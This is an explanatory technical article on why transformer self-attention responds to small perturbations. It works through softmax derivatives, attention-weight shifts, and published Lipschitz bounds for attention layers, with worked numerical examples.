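# Why self-attention is sensitive to small perturbations, and how shifted attention weights lead to wrong transformer outputs

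## What a self-attention layer computes, and what sensitivity means

A transformer is a neural network that computes a prediction from a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the pieces of an image. Its self-attention operation passes information between the items of the sequence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), Jurafsky and Martin call it the standard architecture for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

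Self-attention connects every item to every other in a single step. People often argue that this is a weakness because a small change to one item reaches all the others at once, grows as it spreads, and leads to a wrong answer. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of the arithmetic behind self-attention.

### One sentence through a layer

In *Transformer*, a Google post about the architecture, Uszkoreit (2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Only the last word shows whether "bank" means a financial institution or the edge of the water, so a network translating the sentence has to get information from "river" to "bank".

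Software first splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, while rarer words are split into several tokens. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared English and German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that the network learns in training. The network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the original design has no other record of word order. A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given layer, and this sum is its first hidden state. Every layer updates the hidden state, which has 512 entries in the original base model.

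A layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine where a token's new information comes from; the values are the information itself. To update "bank", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token in the sentence (multiply matching entries, then add up the results) and scales it. For a query token *i* and a key token *j*, the whole calculation is

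$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j .$$

Here *s* is the attention score. Dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key (8 for a key with 64 entries) keeps scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights *a*, which are positive and sum to one. The full set of weights for one query token is its attention distribution. The output *o* is the average of all the values, weighted by attention. If "river" has a large weight in the distribution of "bank", the new vector for "bank" contains much of the value of "river". Uszkoreit reports this pattern in an English–French model.

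The softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last score to 2 changes the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first two tokens each lose more than a third of their weight, although their own scores have not changed.

Each layer of the original model runs this calculation in eight parallel attention heads, each with its own learned matrices and attention distributions. The layer joins the heads' outputs, mixes them with one more matrix, and adds the result to the incoming hidden state. This addition, called the residual connection, carries the old content forward alongside the new. Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after the addition, but leading models such as GPT and LLaMA normalise before attention (Rigollet,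 2026, *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*).

The second half of the layer is a feed-forward block, which consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. It also has a residual connection and normalisation around it. The block processes each position separately. Tokens interact only in the attention part of the layer, as Rigollet points out. A change to "river" can therefore affect the hidden state of "bank" only through attention. After the last layer (the sixth in the original transformer), a final matrix and another softmax turn a hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

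Text generators write from left to right, so a token must not draw on tokens that come after it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If "river" comes after "bank", then "bank" cannot draw on "river", and the later position has to combine the two. A changed token can therefore affect only its own position and those after it. Encoder models such as BERT process a finished text and have no causal mask, so a change can also affect earlier positions.

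To process images, a transformer needs only a different first step. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture of *H* by *W* pixels into squares of side *P*, which gives *HW/P²* patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned matrix converts the pixel values of each patch into an embedding, which the network then processes as it would a word's. An extra token, the class token, corresponds to no part of the picture. The classifier uses only this token's hidden state after the last layer, so a change anywhere in the picture can alter the answer only by changing that vector.

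### Output change divided by input change

In its simplest sense, sensitivity is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input. Even for a single network, this ratio depends on the input, the direction and size of the perturbation, and which output is measured, which could be a hidden state, an attention weight, a probability or the final answer.

The last of these choices can change how sensitive a model appears. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted text for GPT-2, an older language model, in six ways. Randomly replacing 30 per cent of the tokens changed the generated text almost as much as randomly replacing 30 per cent of the words (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from zero to one). Judged by the generated text alone, the model would seem equally sensitive to both, but its prediction error rose from 3.9 on clean text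 to 8.6 in one case and 7.4 in the other.

For very small changes, calculus supplies an exact tool. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and it predicts the effect of a small change δ:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,\delta .$$

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies this formula to the last step of a language model, from the final hidden state to the next-token probabilities. A Jacobian stretches changes in some directions more than others. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any tiny change, which matters when an attacker is searching for the worst direction. Rounding errors aren't chosen to point in that direction, so they are better described by the typical stretch for a change in a random direction. The spectral norm can be much larger than this typical stretch, so using it to describe ordinary noise exaggerates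 how fragile a network is.

The Jacobian belongs to one input. To cover all of them, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, use the largest ratio that any pair of inputs can produce:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

This is the Lipschitz constant, where "sup" means the least upper bound, in effect the maximum. For a smooth function with a finite constant, it equals the largest Jacobian norm at any point. Some functions have no finite constant. The exponential, for example, gets steeper without limit, so no fixed ratio covers every pair of points. A local Lipschitz constant compares only inputs near a given one, which is often more useful. Both constants depend on the measure of distance, such as Euclidean distance or the largest change in any single entry.

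The product of the Lipschitz constants of successive layers is an upper limit on how much the layers together can enlarge a change. Six layers that can each at most double a change can together enlarge it at most 64 times. The true maximum may be much lower, because the change that one layer stretches most may not leave that layer in the direction that the next one stretches most.

### Tiny numbers, bounded pixels, replaced words

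Experiments on transformers use three quite different kinds of perturbation, and "small" does not mean the same thing in each.

The cleanest kind of perturbation is a tiny numerical change to embeddings or hidden states. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) add a random vector of fixed length, between 0.00025 and 0.0005, to a prompt's embeddings. They change the embeddings rather than the text so that they can control the size of the change. Much smaller changes disappear in the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic, while much larger ones alter the first generated token, so the runs being compared are no longer nearly identical. Users can't type such a change, but differences in rounding between runs of the same model can act in a similar way.

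With images, an experimenter can change the input itself by small amounts, usually with a limit on how much any one pixel can change. If the limit is low enough, a person sees no difference. Attackers use derivatives to find the change within that limit that harms the model's output most. Other attacks can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small square.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because nothing lies between one word and the next in the vocabulary. *PerturbScore* (2023) notes that continuous changes to language can only be made in the embeddings. A "small" change to text means replacing a letter or word, which is often a large change inside the network. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) gives the example of "I love you" becoming "I the you", where replacing one token destroys the meaning. According to *SemRoDe* (2024), a word substitution amounts to adding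 a large vector in embedding space, and this vector is hard to predict or set in advance because it differs for each pair of words. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the sizes of embedding changes and token swaps in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The embedding changes it studies, 0.001 to 0.002 per entry, are between 3 and 7 per cent of the size of the nearest possible token swap, so even the smallest swap is some 15 to 30 times larger.

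The ratio of output change to input change loses its meaning when the two inputs differ in length, which can happen with typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how a slip such as "porblem" for "problem" can break a familiar token into rare fragments. This can lengthen the sequence and shift every later token to a new position. Chan and colleagues, who compared hidden states before and after such errors, warn that their similarity figures combine the effect of the new token split with any change in the representation.

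Geometry may not explain every successful attack on text. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) traces such attacks to two sources. Some work in embedding space, much as tiny pixel changes do. Others exploit words that occur mostly in examples of one class by chance, which happens when the vocabulary is large and the training data is limited. The network learns to treat these words as evidence for that class, so swapping one in can flip the answer without any amplification. A successful word attack is therefore weaker evidence about attention than a successful pixel attack.

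### Three claims in one argument

The argument from global connections to wrong answers strings together three claims, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the rest.

Changing one token shifts the attention of other tokens, since the softmax makes the weights depend on one another. A transformer would be of little use otherwise. Uszkoreit describes a pair of English sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other. The two nouns have different genders in French, so the translation of "it" depends on which noun it refers to. One attention head in the encoder moved its weight from one noun to the other accordingly, and both translations were correct. To assess sensitivity, we need to measure how far the weights move for a change of a given size. The output can also change while the weights stay the same, because a changed value vector affects every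 weighted average that includes it.

Global connections let a change in one token reach every other token, but they don't by themselves amplify it. Vaswani and colleagues showed that self-attention links any two positions in a constant number of steps, whereas a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring positions, needs a stack of layers. If a token receives one per cent of another token's attention and the weights stay fixed, only one per cent of a change in its value reaches that other token. Vaswani and colleagues listed the loss of resolution from this averaging as a drawback, which multiple heads were meant to offset. A change grows only if something outweighs the dilution, such as a large shift in the attention weights or learned matrices that enlarge what passes through them.

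The remaining claim is that the shifted attention causes the wrong output. When a network fails after a typo, its attention has usually changed, but so have its values and feed-forward outputs, and any of these might be responsible. A large attention weight also doesn't prove influence, because some heads put much of their weight on a token that contributes little information (an attention sink). Many internal changes don't alter the output text at all. For example, a model that always picks the most probable token will produce the same token unless the change makes another one more probable.

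Proofs, measurements, attacks and interventions provide different kinds of evidence. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that may never occur, while a measurement covers only the models and inputs tested. Zhang and colleagues studied two GPT-2 heads to which earlier work had assigned the same role. For embedding changes of up to 0.0005 per entry, they could prove that the most-attended token stays the same on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other. A failed proof does not establish that the token would change. An attack shows that a harmful input exists if it succeeds, but shows little if it fails. Interventions, which alter one component and hold the rest fixed, give the most direct evidence of cause, but only under certain conditions. Chan and colleagues copied the output of single heads from a run on clean text into a run on corrupted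 text. They could do this only for corruptions that keep the number of tokens the same, and they describe the recovery they saw as an association within that set-up.

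## How one changed token moves the attention weights of others

Replacing "river" with "road" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" changes the vector an encoder computes for "bank", even though "bank" itself is unchanged. Every other token enters the first attention layer with the same hidden state as before, so the difference must come from the replaced token. Its new hidden state gives it a new query, key and value, and each of these affects the layer's output differently.

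### One row and one column of scores

The scores of one attention head form a table with a row for each query token and a column for each key token. The changed token's new key alters only its column, which contains the scores for that token from every token that can attend to it. Its new query alters only its row, which contains its scores for other tokens and itself. Its new value doesn't change any scores in the table, only the averages that the layer computes afterwards.

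An image transformer with 196 patches and a class token has 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention scores per head. Changing one patch alters 393 of them, about one per cent. But the softmax normalizes each row, and every row contains at least one altered score, so in general all 38,809 weights change, most of them by very little.

Under a causal mask, changing one token alters exactly as many attention scores as the text has tokens, but its position determines which ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its own attention weight is always one. Changing it can move attention weights only through its new key, which changes one score for each later token. No other token can attend to the last token, so changing that token redistributes only its own attention.

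### Changed values and changed weights

When weights and values both change, the output for token *i* changes by

$$\Delta o_i=\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{value path}}+\underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_{ij}\,v_j}_{\text{weight path}}+\sum_j \Delta a_{ij}\,\Delta v_j .$$

The value path is the change that would occur if the weights stayed fixed, and the weight path is the change that would occur if the values did. The last sum multiplies the two kinds of change together. For tiny perturbations it is negligible, which leaves only the two paths. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, derive both for a model that forecasts road traffic, where each token is a time step. For a query token *i* and a different, slightly changed token *j*, their result amounts to

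$$\delta o_i=a_{ij}\,\delta v_j+a_{ij}\,(v_j-o_i)\,\delta s_{ij},\qquad \delta s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot\delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Both terms contain the attention weight that *i* already gives to *j*. If that weight is close to zero, a tiny change to *j* has almost no effect on *i* through either term. The weights in a row sum to one, so the average influence of another token shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* in a sequence of *T* tokens, as Hankemeier and Schilling point out. But a token that holds a third of a row's weight has a strong influence however long the sequence is.

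A changed token's effect through the attention weights also depends on the difference between its value vector and the current output, which is the weighted average of all the value vectors. Moving weight towards the token changes the output only if its value vector differs from that average. If every token had the same value vector, changing the weights would not change the output.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) arrives at the same two terms for the gradients that train a network, and calls them the direct value gradient and routing feedback. It also describes a design that computes scores from only some of the entries in a vector. A change confined to the other entries doesn't affect the weights, so it moves the output only by the weight times the change.

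Similarly, in ordinary attention with the query held fixed, the score between two tokens changes only when the vector used to compute the key changes along one particular direction. If that vector has 512 entries, a random change of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.04 along that direction. Random noise therefore has little effect on any particular score, while an attacker who knows the query can make the whole change along that direction.

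The changed token's own output has an extra term, because its query has changed too:

$$\sum_m a_{jm}\,v_m\,\frac{(k_m-\bar k_j)\cdot\delta q_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Here *k̄* is the attention-weighted average of the keys. Tokens whose keys point further than *k̄* in the direction of the query change gain weight, and the others lose it. The token's attention to itself isn't a separate factor, so even when it is close to zero, all the token's attention to others can still be redistributed. Hankemeier and Schilling's bound for this case multiplies the query term by the token's attention to itself, but their own derivative has no such factor, so the bound can be too small.

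### Why one token's gain is the others' loss

The weight path depends on how the softmax turns changed scores into changed weights. Write *p* for the weights in one row and *s* for the scores. A small rise in the score of token *j* increases the numerator of its own weight and the denominator that all the weights in the row share. The rule for differentiating a quotient gives

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_j}=p_j(1-p_j),\qquad \frac{\partial p_m}{\partial s_j}=-p_m p_j\quad(m\neq j),$$

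or, for the whole row at once,

$$J=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

The matrix diag(*p*), which has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, accounts for the larger numerators. The matrix *pp*ᵀ, whose entries are the products of pairs of weights, accounts for the larger denominator.

Every column of *J* sums to zero, so whatever weight one token gains, the others lose. Each of the others loses the same fraction of its weight, so those with the most weight lose the most. This remains exactly true for large changes to a single score, because the ratio between the weights of any two other tokens depends only on their own scores.

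The rows of *J* also sum to zero, so adding the same number to every score, as a new query might, leaves the attention weights unchanged.

### Four tokens

The size of the change matters. For example, a row could have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, with single numbers as the values, 1, 0, 0 and −1, and only the last token's score could be raised.

| Last score | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
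| 0 | 0.610, 0.225, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.605, 0.223, 0.082, 0.090 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.399, 0.147, 0.054, 0.399 | 0 |

For the small rise, the formula above predicts a change of 0.083 × (−1 − 0.53) × 0.1, or about −0.013, which matches the actual change. A rise of 2 lowers the output by 0.53, more than the 0.25 expected at the same rate, because the last token's influence grows with its weight.

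The first three tokens each lose 35 per cent of their weight. The first token's loss causes about two fifths of the fall in the output, although neither its score nor its value has changed. A score of 4 for the changed token brings the output to −0.72, but no score can take it below −1, because an average of fixed values stays within their range.

A real change to a token usually alters its value as well as its key. Suppose that the last token's value goes from −1 to 1 while its score rises from 0 to 2. The change in value alone would raise the output by 0.17, and the change in attention weights alone would lower it by 0.53. The output actually rises by 0.27, to 0.80, because the product of the two changes adds another 0.63. This product is negligible for tiny perturbations, but here it is the largest of the three terms. An analysis that adds only the two separate effects can therefore get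 even the direction of the output change wrong when a word is replaced.

### How far a score must rise to dominate

Exponentials make large score changes much more powerful than small ones. In a row of *n* tokens with equal scores, each has a weight of 1/*n*. If one score rises by Δ, that token's weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1},$$

which reaches one half when Δ = ln(*n* − 1). For the 197 tokens of the image transformer, this threshold is about 5.3. The token starts with 0.5 per cent of the weight. A rise of 1 gives it 1.4 per cent, a rise of 3 gives it 9 per cent, and a rise of 7 gives it 85 per cent. Each additional point multiplies the ratio between its weight and everyone else's combined weight by 2.7.

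Longer sequences protect much less against large changes in a token's attention score than against tiny ones. In a uniform row, the effect of a tiny change falls in proportion to the number of tokens. The score increase needed to give one token half the weight grows only logarithmically, from 6.9 for 1,024 tokens to 11.5 for 100,000. A 100,000-token sequence is about 500 times as long as the image transformer's, but the required increase is only slightly more than twice as large.

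Changing a key can raise its score by at most the length of the query times the length of the key change, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. For example, if a query has 64 entries of about 1 each, its length is about 8, and the score can rise by no more than about the length of the key change. A rise of 5.3 would then require the key to move by at least about two thirds of the length of a key with entries of similar size. A replaced word might move the key that far, but a tiny perturbation in a single layer can't. Longer queries reduce the change needed, and the softmax doesn't limit how long they can become during training.

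The token's weight also responds fastest to its own score at the threshold. The derivative *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.005 when the token has 1/197 of the weight and about fifty times larger, 0.25, when it has half. Above half, the derivative falls again because less weight remains for the token to gain.

### How steep the softmax can be

Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the change in the attention weights is never more than half the change in the scores, provided both are measured with the same ℓp norm. These norms include Euclidean length, the sum of the absolute changes and the largest single change. Many earlier analyses had assumed a limit of 1 on this ratio, and one had reported 1/4.

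No smaller constant would make the limit valid. If size is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change, the softmax reaches the limit exactly when one token holds half the weight, as it does at the ln(*n* − 1) threshold. If size is measured by Euclidean length, a row of more than two tokens approaches the limit but never reaches it, as two tokens approach half the weight each and the rest approach zero.

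Nair added small random perturbations to attention scores from vision transformers and two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B. The ratio never exceeded the limit of one half, but it reached 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. These are the highest values over all the rows tested, so they show that very sensitive rows occur, but not how common they are.

Because of the 1/2 limit, by any one of these measures the softmax always shrinks small changes. If an attention layer amplifies a change, the amplification must come from the learned matrices, either when they turn hidden states into scores or when they produce the values that the new weights multiply. Bounds on a whole attention layer therefore combine the softmax limit with the sizes of the inputs and the matrices.

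Most rows are less sensitive than the limit allows, and their own weights can supply a closer estimate. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the largest factor by which the softmax can stretch a tiny change, in Euclidean length, is at most

$$p_{(1)}\,\bigl(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\bigr),$$

where the subscripts mark the largest and second-largest weights. The original four-token row has a true factor of 0.352. This formula gives 0.375, while an older one that uses only the largest weight, 2*p*(1 − *p*), gives 0.476.

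Yudin and colleagues compared such bounds with exact values in a large vision transformer processing ImageNet photographs. Their formula had a mean relative error of 0.035, and the older formula had an error of 0.85. Using the largest weight itself as the bound gave an error of about 20. When one token has nearly all the weight, this bound is close to 1, although the true factor is close to zero.

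By this measure, a row is insensitive when one token has all the weight, which makes the factor zero, or when many tokens share the weight equally, since the factor for *n* tokens is only 1/*n*. A row is most sensitive when two tokens each have half the weight.

### Why uniform attention can look insensitive or maximally sensitive

Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about uniform attention. He measures the change in the scores by the largest change to any single score, and the change in the weights by the sum of the absolute changes to all the weights. Half of that sum is the share of attention that moved from some tokens to others.

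His factor has an exact formula, and the proof is short. Suppose that no score may move by more than a small amount ε. The total change in the weights is a convex function of the score changes, so it is greatest when every score moves by the full ε, some up and some down. Let *S* be the group of tokens whose scores rise, with combined weight *p*(*S*). Applying the softmax derivative, a token in the group gains 2ε times its own weight times 1 − *p*(*S*), and a token outside it loses 2ε times its own weight times *p*(*S*). Adding up the absolute changes gives 4ε*p*(*S*)(1 − *p*(*S*)). The worst case is the group that makes this largest:

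$$\theta(p)=4\max_S\,p(S)\,\bigl(1-p(S)\bigr).$$

The factor θ depends on how evenly the weight can be split between two groups of tokens. It equals 1 if some group holds exactly half the weight, and it falls to zero only if one token holds all of it. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are less evenly spread than four weights of 0.25, but both rows have a factor of 1 because both can be split into equal halves.

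Jaca and colleagues describe this result as a generalisation of the 1/2 bound. When changes are measured by the largest change in any single score or weight, Nair's analysis gives a row's sensitivity as the maximum of 2*p*(1 − *p*) over individual tokens. Emadi's formula contains the same product but takes the maximum over groups of tokens of any size. In a long uniform row, a small change in the scores can shift much more weight to or from half the tokens together than to or from any single token.

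| Row of weights | Largest stretch in Euclidean length | Emadi's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens with 0.01 each | 0.01 | 1 |
| Two tokens with half each | 0.5 | 1 |
| The original four-token row | 0.352 | 0.951 |
| One token with 0.9, 99 sharing the rest equally | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| One token with everything | 0 | 0 |

If 50 of the scores in the uniform row of 100 tokens rise by 0.1 and the other 50 fall by 0.1, half the weights rise from 0.010 to about 0.011 and the others fall to about 0.009. In Euclidean length, the scores change by 1 and the weights by 0.01, so the ratio is 0.01. Emadi's measure compares the largest score change, which is 0.1, with the sum of the absolute weight changes, which is also 0.1, so the ratio is 1. Euclidean length gives a smaller ratio for the same perturbation because it makes the input change look large by combining 100 small score changes, and the output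 change look small because no single weight moves far.

The more useful measure depends on what has changed. When one token's key changes, only one score changes in every other token's row. A small rise δ in that score moves a share *p*(1 − *p*)δ of the weight, or about δ/100 in the uniform row. A long uniform row is therefore insensitive to one slightly changed key, whatever the row's θ.

Emadi's worst case requires many scores to change together in the right pattern. A new query can change all the scores in the changed token's row. After the first layer, many tokens have new hidden states, so whole rows can shift at once. Emadi's factor measures only how much attention can move. The output hardly changes if the tokens that gain attention have similar value vectors to the tokens that lose it.

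A low factor by either measure does not protect a row against a large change in scores. Suppose that one of 197 tokens has 99 per cent of the weight and the other 196 share the rest equally. Tiny changes in the scores barely alter these weights, since the row's Euclidean stretch is about 0.01 and its θ is 0.04. But the leading token's score is only 9.9 points above the others, so another token can match its weight if its score rises by 9.9 points.

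### Sharper attention during training

Emadi's formula implies that θ falls far only when attention is very concentrated. If the largest weight *p* in a row is at least one half, θ is exactly 4*p*(1 − *p*). Otherwise, θ is at least 1 − *p*², so a row whose largest weight is 0.3 has a θ of at least 0.91. This bound holds because adding up the tokens' weights one at a time moves the total by at most *p* per step, so the total just before or just after it passes one half must be close to one half.

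Emadi tested this by training three language models of 774 million parameters on web text, each from a different random starting point. They had 36 layers and the general design of GPT-2, with normalisation before attention. He sampled 512 rows at a time from the first, middle and last layers, leaving out the earliest positions, where a token has few others to attend to. Finding the best split exactly is too slow for long rows, so he sorted the weights and cut the list at the point closest to equal halves, which gives a lower bound on the true θ. For rows of 8 and 16 tokens, he also checked the formula by trying every possible split, and it matched to within rounding error.

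Attention became much sharper as the models trained. Attention entropy, scaled so that a uniform row scores 1, fell from 0.987 to 0.726, and the average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174. Yet the median θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer at every check, so throughout training at least half the sampled rows in each layer were close to maximally sensitive in Emadi's sense.

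A minority of rows did become less sensitive. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the estimates ended between 0.26 and 0.58 across the three models. The largest weights in these rows approached 0.9, for which the exact formula gives 0.36.

The same training looks different when changes are measured by Euclidean length. A row with a largest weight of 0.010 can multiply a tiny change by at most 0.010. For a row with a largest weight of 0.174, that maximum is at least 0.144, more than 14 times as much. On this measure, the sharpening that Emadi observed would have made a typical row considerably more sensitive, at least until single tokens began to take most of the weight.

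Each run lasted only 2,000 updates and 131 million tokens, so the results don't show what happens in fully trained models. A high θ also doesn't distinguish a working network from a failed one. Emadi trained three more models with normalisation after attention, and two stopped improving early. Their attention stayed almost uniform, which made θ even closer to 1 than in the models that learned.

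## Worst-case bounds on the output of an attention layer

A bound on a whole attention layer must account for the inputs and learned matrices as well as the softmax. Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, so no such bound exists in that case.

### A token at zero

The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let a token's query, key and value all equal the token itself, with a constant *a* multiplying the scores, so that token *i* gives token *j* a score of *a x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub>*. The output *f<sub>i</sub>* is the average of all the tokens under the attention weights *p<sub>ij</sub>*. Its derivative with respect to the token's own value is

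$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=p_{ii}+a\,\mathrm{Var}_i+a\,p_{ii}\,x_i\,(x_i-f_i),\qquad \mathrm{Var}_i=\sum_j p_{ij}x_j^2-f_i^2 .$$

The first term is the value path. The other two make up the weight path. The second term comes from the change in the token's query, and the third from the change in its key. Var is the attention-weighted variance of the tokens, so it measures how widely they spread around the output.

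When token *i* is zero, its query is zero, so all its scores are zero and each of the *N* tokens receives a weight of 1/*N*. The third term vanishes, which leaves 1/*N* plus *a* times the ordinary variance of the tokens. Moving the other tokens further apart increases that variance, and therefore the derivative, without limit, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Tokens 0, 10 and −10 have a mean of zero and a variance of (0 + 100 + 100)/3, or 66.7. If *a* is 1, the derivative is 67.0, of which only 0.33 comes from the value path. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, the variance is 6,667.

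The steep stretch is short, however. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises its output from 0 to 0.67, as the derivative predicts. Moving it to 0.1 raises the output to 5.8, and moving it to 1 raises it to just under 10, where it levels off because it is still an average of the tokens. With tokens ten times as large, the output covers ten times the range while the input moves a tenth as far, so the ratio of output change to input change is a hundred times as high. The theorem is about this ratio, and doesn't imply that a tiny perturbation can produce an unlimited output from a given set of tokens.

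Kim and colleagues extended the argument to vectors and to every ℓp norm. Adding constant bias terms to the queries and keys does not remove the problem. When they searched numerically for inputs with a large Jacobian, its norm kept growing. They expected training problems when some inputs are near zero and others are large.

### Attention based on distance

As a remedy, they proposed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the squared distance between query and key:

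$$s_{ij}=-\frac{\lVert q_i-k_j\rVert^2}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Expanding the square gives twice the dot product, minus the squared lengths of the query and the key. The query's length is the same for the whole row, so the softmax cancels it. The result is ordinary attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys.

Kim and colleagues proved that L2 attention can still lack a finite Lipschitz constant if the query and key matrices differ. Suppose, for example, that the two tokens are 10 and 0, each query equals its token, each key equals twice its token, and there is no scaling. The first token's query is then 10, and the keys are 20 and 0. Both keys are at a distance of 10 from the query, so each token gets half the weight. If the second token rises by 0.001, the first token's output falls by about 0.1, a ratio of nearly 100. Larger tokens can make this ratio arbitrarily high.

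Tying the query and key matrices, so that a token's query and key are the same vector, prevents distant tokens from getting as much attention as near ones, which is what let the variance grow without bound. Each token's query is then at distance zero from its own key, so that key gets the highest possible score. A token at distance *r* gets at most e<sup>−r²</sup> times as much weight, and its contribution to the variance is at most *r*²e<sup>−r²</sup>, which never exceeds 0.37.

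Distant tokens can still hold much of the attention weight if there are many of them. If *N* − 1 tokens are clustered at distance *r*, they jointly hold half the weight when *r*² = ln(*N* − 1), so the variance can grow roughly as the logarithm of the sequence length *N*. The published bound grows at this rate when changes are measured by their largest single entry. In a numerical search over sequence lengths from 100 to 1,000, for a layer with one head and one-dimensional tokens, the largest sensitivities found grew at about the same rate. When changes are measured by Euclidean norm, the bound for the same attention grows as √*N* log *N*.

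Kim and colleagues trained character-level language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Replacing the dot product with an L2 distance barely changed the test loss, and tying the matrices raised it slightly. The increase was larger in shallow models. With two layers and a fixed learning rate, the loss was 1.061 for ordinary attention and 1.168 for tied L2 attention. But ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers at a fixed rate, while the L2 models trained stably up to 18, the deepest that fitted on one graphics processor. The best losses at any depth were 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.008 for L2.

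A stricter version divided the attention output by its bound, so that the attention step could only shrink changes in its input. Its loss was 1.246 with two layers and reached its lowest value, 1.029, with 16. A guaranteed limit on sensitivity therefore increased the number of layers needed more than it reduced final accuracy, at least in models of this size.

### Why normalisation makes a bound possible

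Most transformers keep the dot product and normalise the tokens instead. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. A simpler variant, RMS normalisation, only fixes the token's length and applies a learned scale. Before the learned scale is applied, a token with 768 entries has a length of √768, or about 27.7. The vectors that enter attention therefore lie within some radius *R* that depends on the learned parameters and not on the text (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024, *How Smooth Is Attention?*). This holds whether the network normalises before attention or after the preceding layer, although in the second case the first layer's input needs a separate limit.

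Within radius *R*, the variance in the proof is at most *R*², which it reaches when half the weight sits at each end of a diameter. Normalisation therefore limits the mechanism but doesn't remove it. For a length of 27.7, the variance can still reach 768.

The normalisation step can also enlarge small differences between inputs, because it divides by a standard deviation that may be small. Emadi bounds the enlargement by the largest learned scale divided by √ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the common setting of ε = 0.00001, the bound is about 316 times the largest scale. A bound on attention for normalised inputs does not include this factor.

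According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), every known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of standard self-attention assumes bounded inputs. Under that assumption, the constant is finite for any fixed sequence length. Kim and colleagues had already warned that a finite constant is little help if it is enormous, so it is more useful to know how large the constant gets.

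### Growth with sequence length

Castin and colleagues treat all *n* tokens as one long vector and measure changes by its Euclidean length. For a single head whose inputs lie within radius *R*, they prove

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(4n+1)+n}\,,\qquad A=\frac{K^{\top}Q}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the query, key and value matrices, and the double bars denote the spectral norm. The bound grows as the square root of sequence length, so a sequence 100 times as long raises it about tenfold. This growth rate is possible when many tokens attend to the same one. The result for causally masked attention has *n* + 1 in place of 4*n* + 1. The proof in the paper's appendix also supports *n* + 1 without a mask, which roughly halves the bound when the scores can be large.

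No bound that grows more slowly than √*n* would hold for all inputs. If *V* leaves vectors unchanged, Castin and colleagues construct inputs with a sensitivity of at least ½√(*n* − 1), provided that *n* is at most 1 + e<sup>2γR²</sup>, where γ depends on the eigenvalues of *A*. In BERT and GPT-2, γ*R*² is roughly 100 to 1,000, so even at the lower figure the condition holds for up to about 10<sup>87</sup> tokens.

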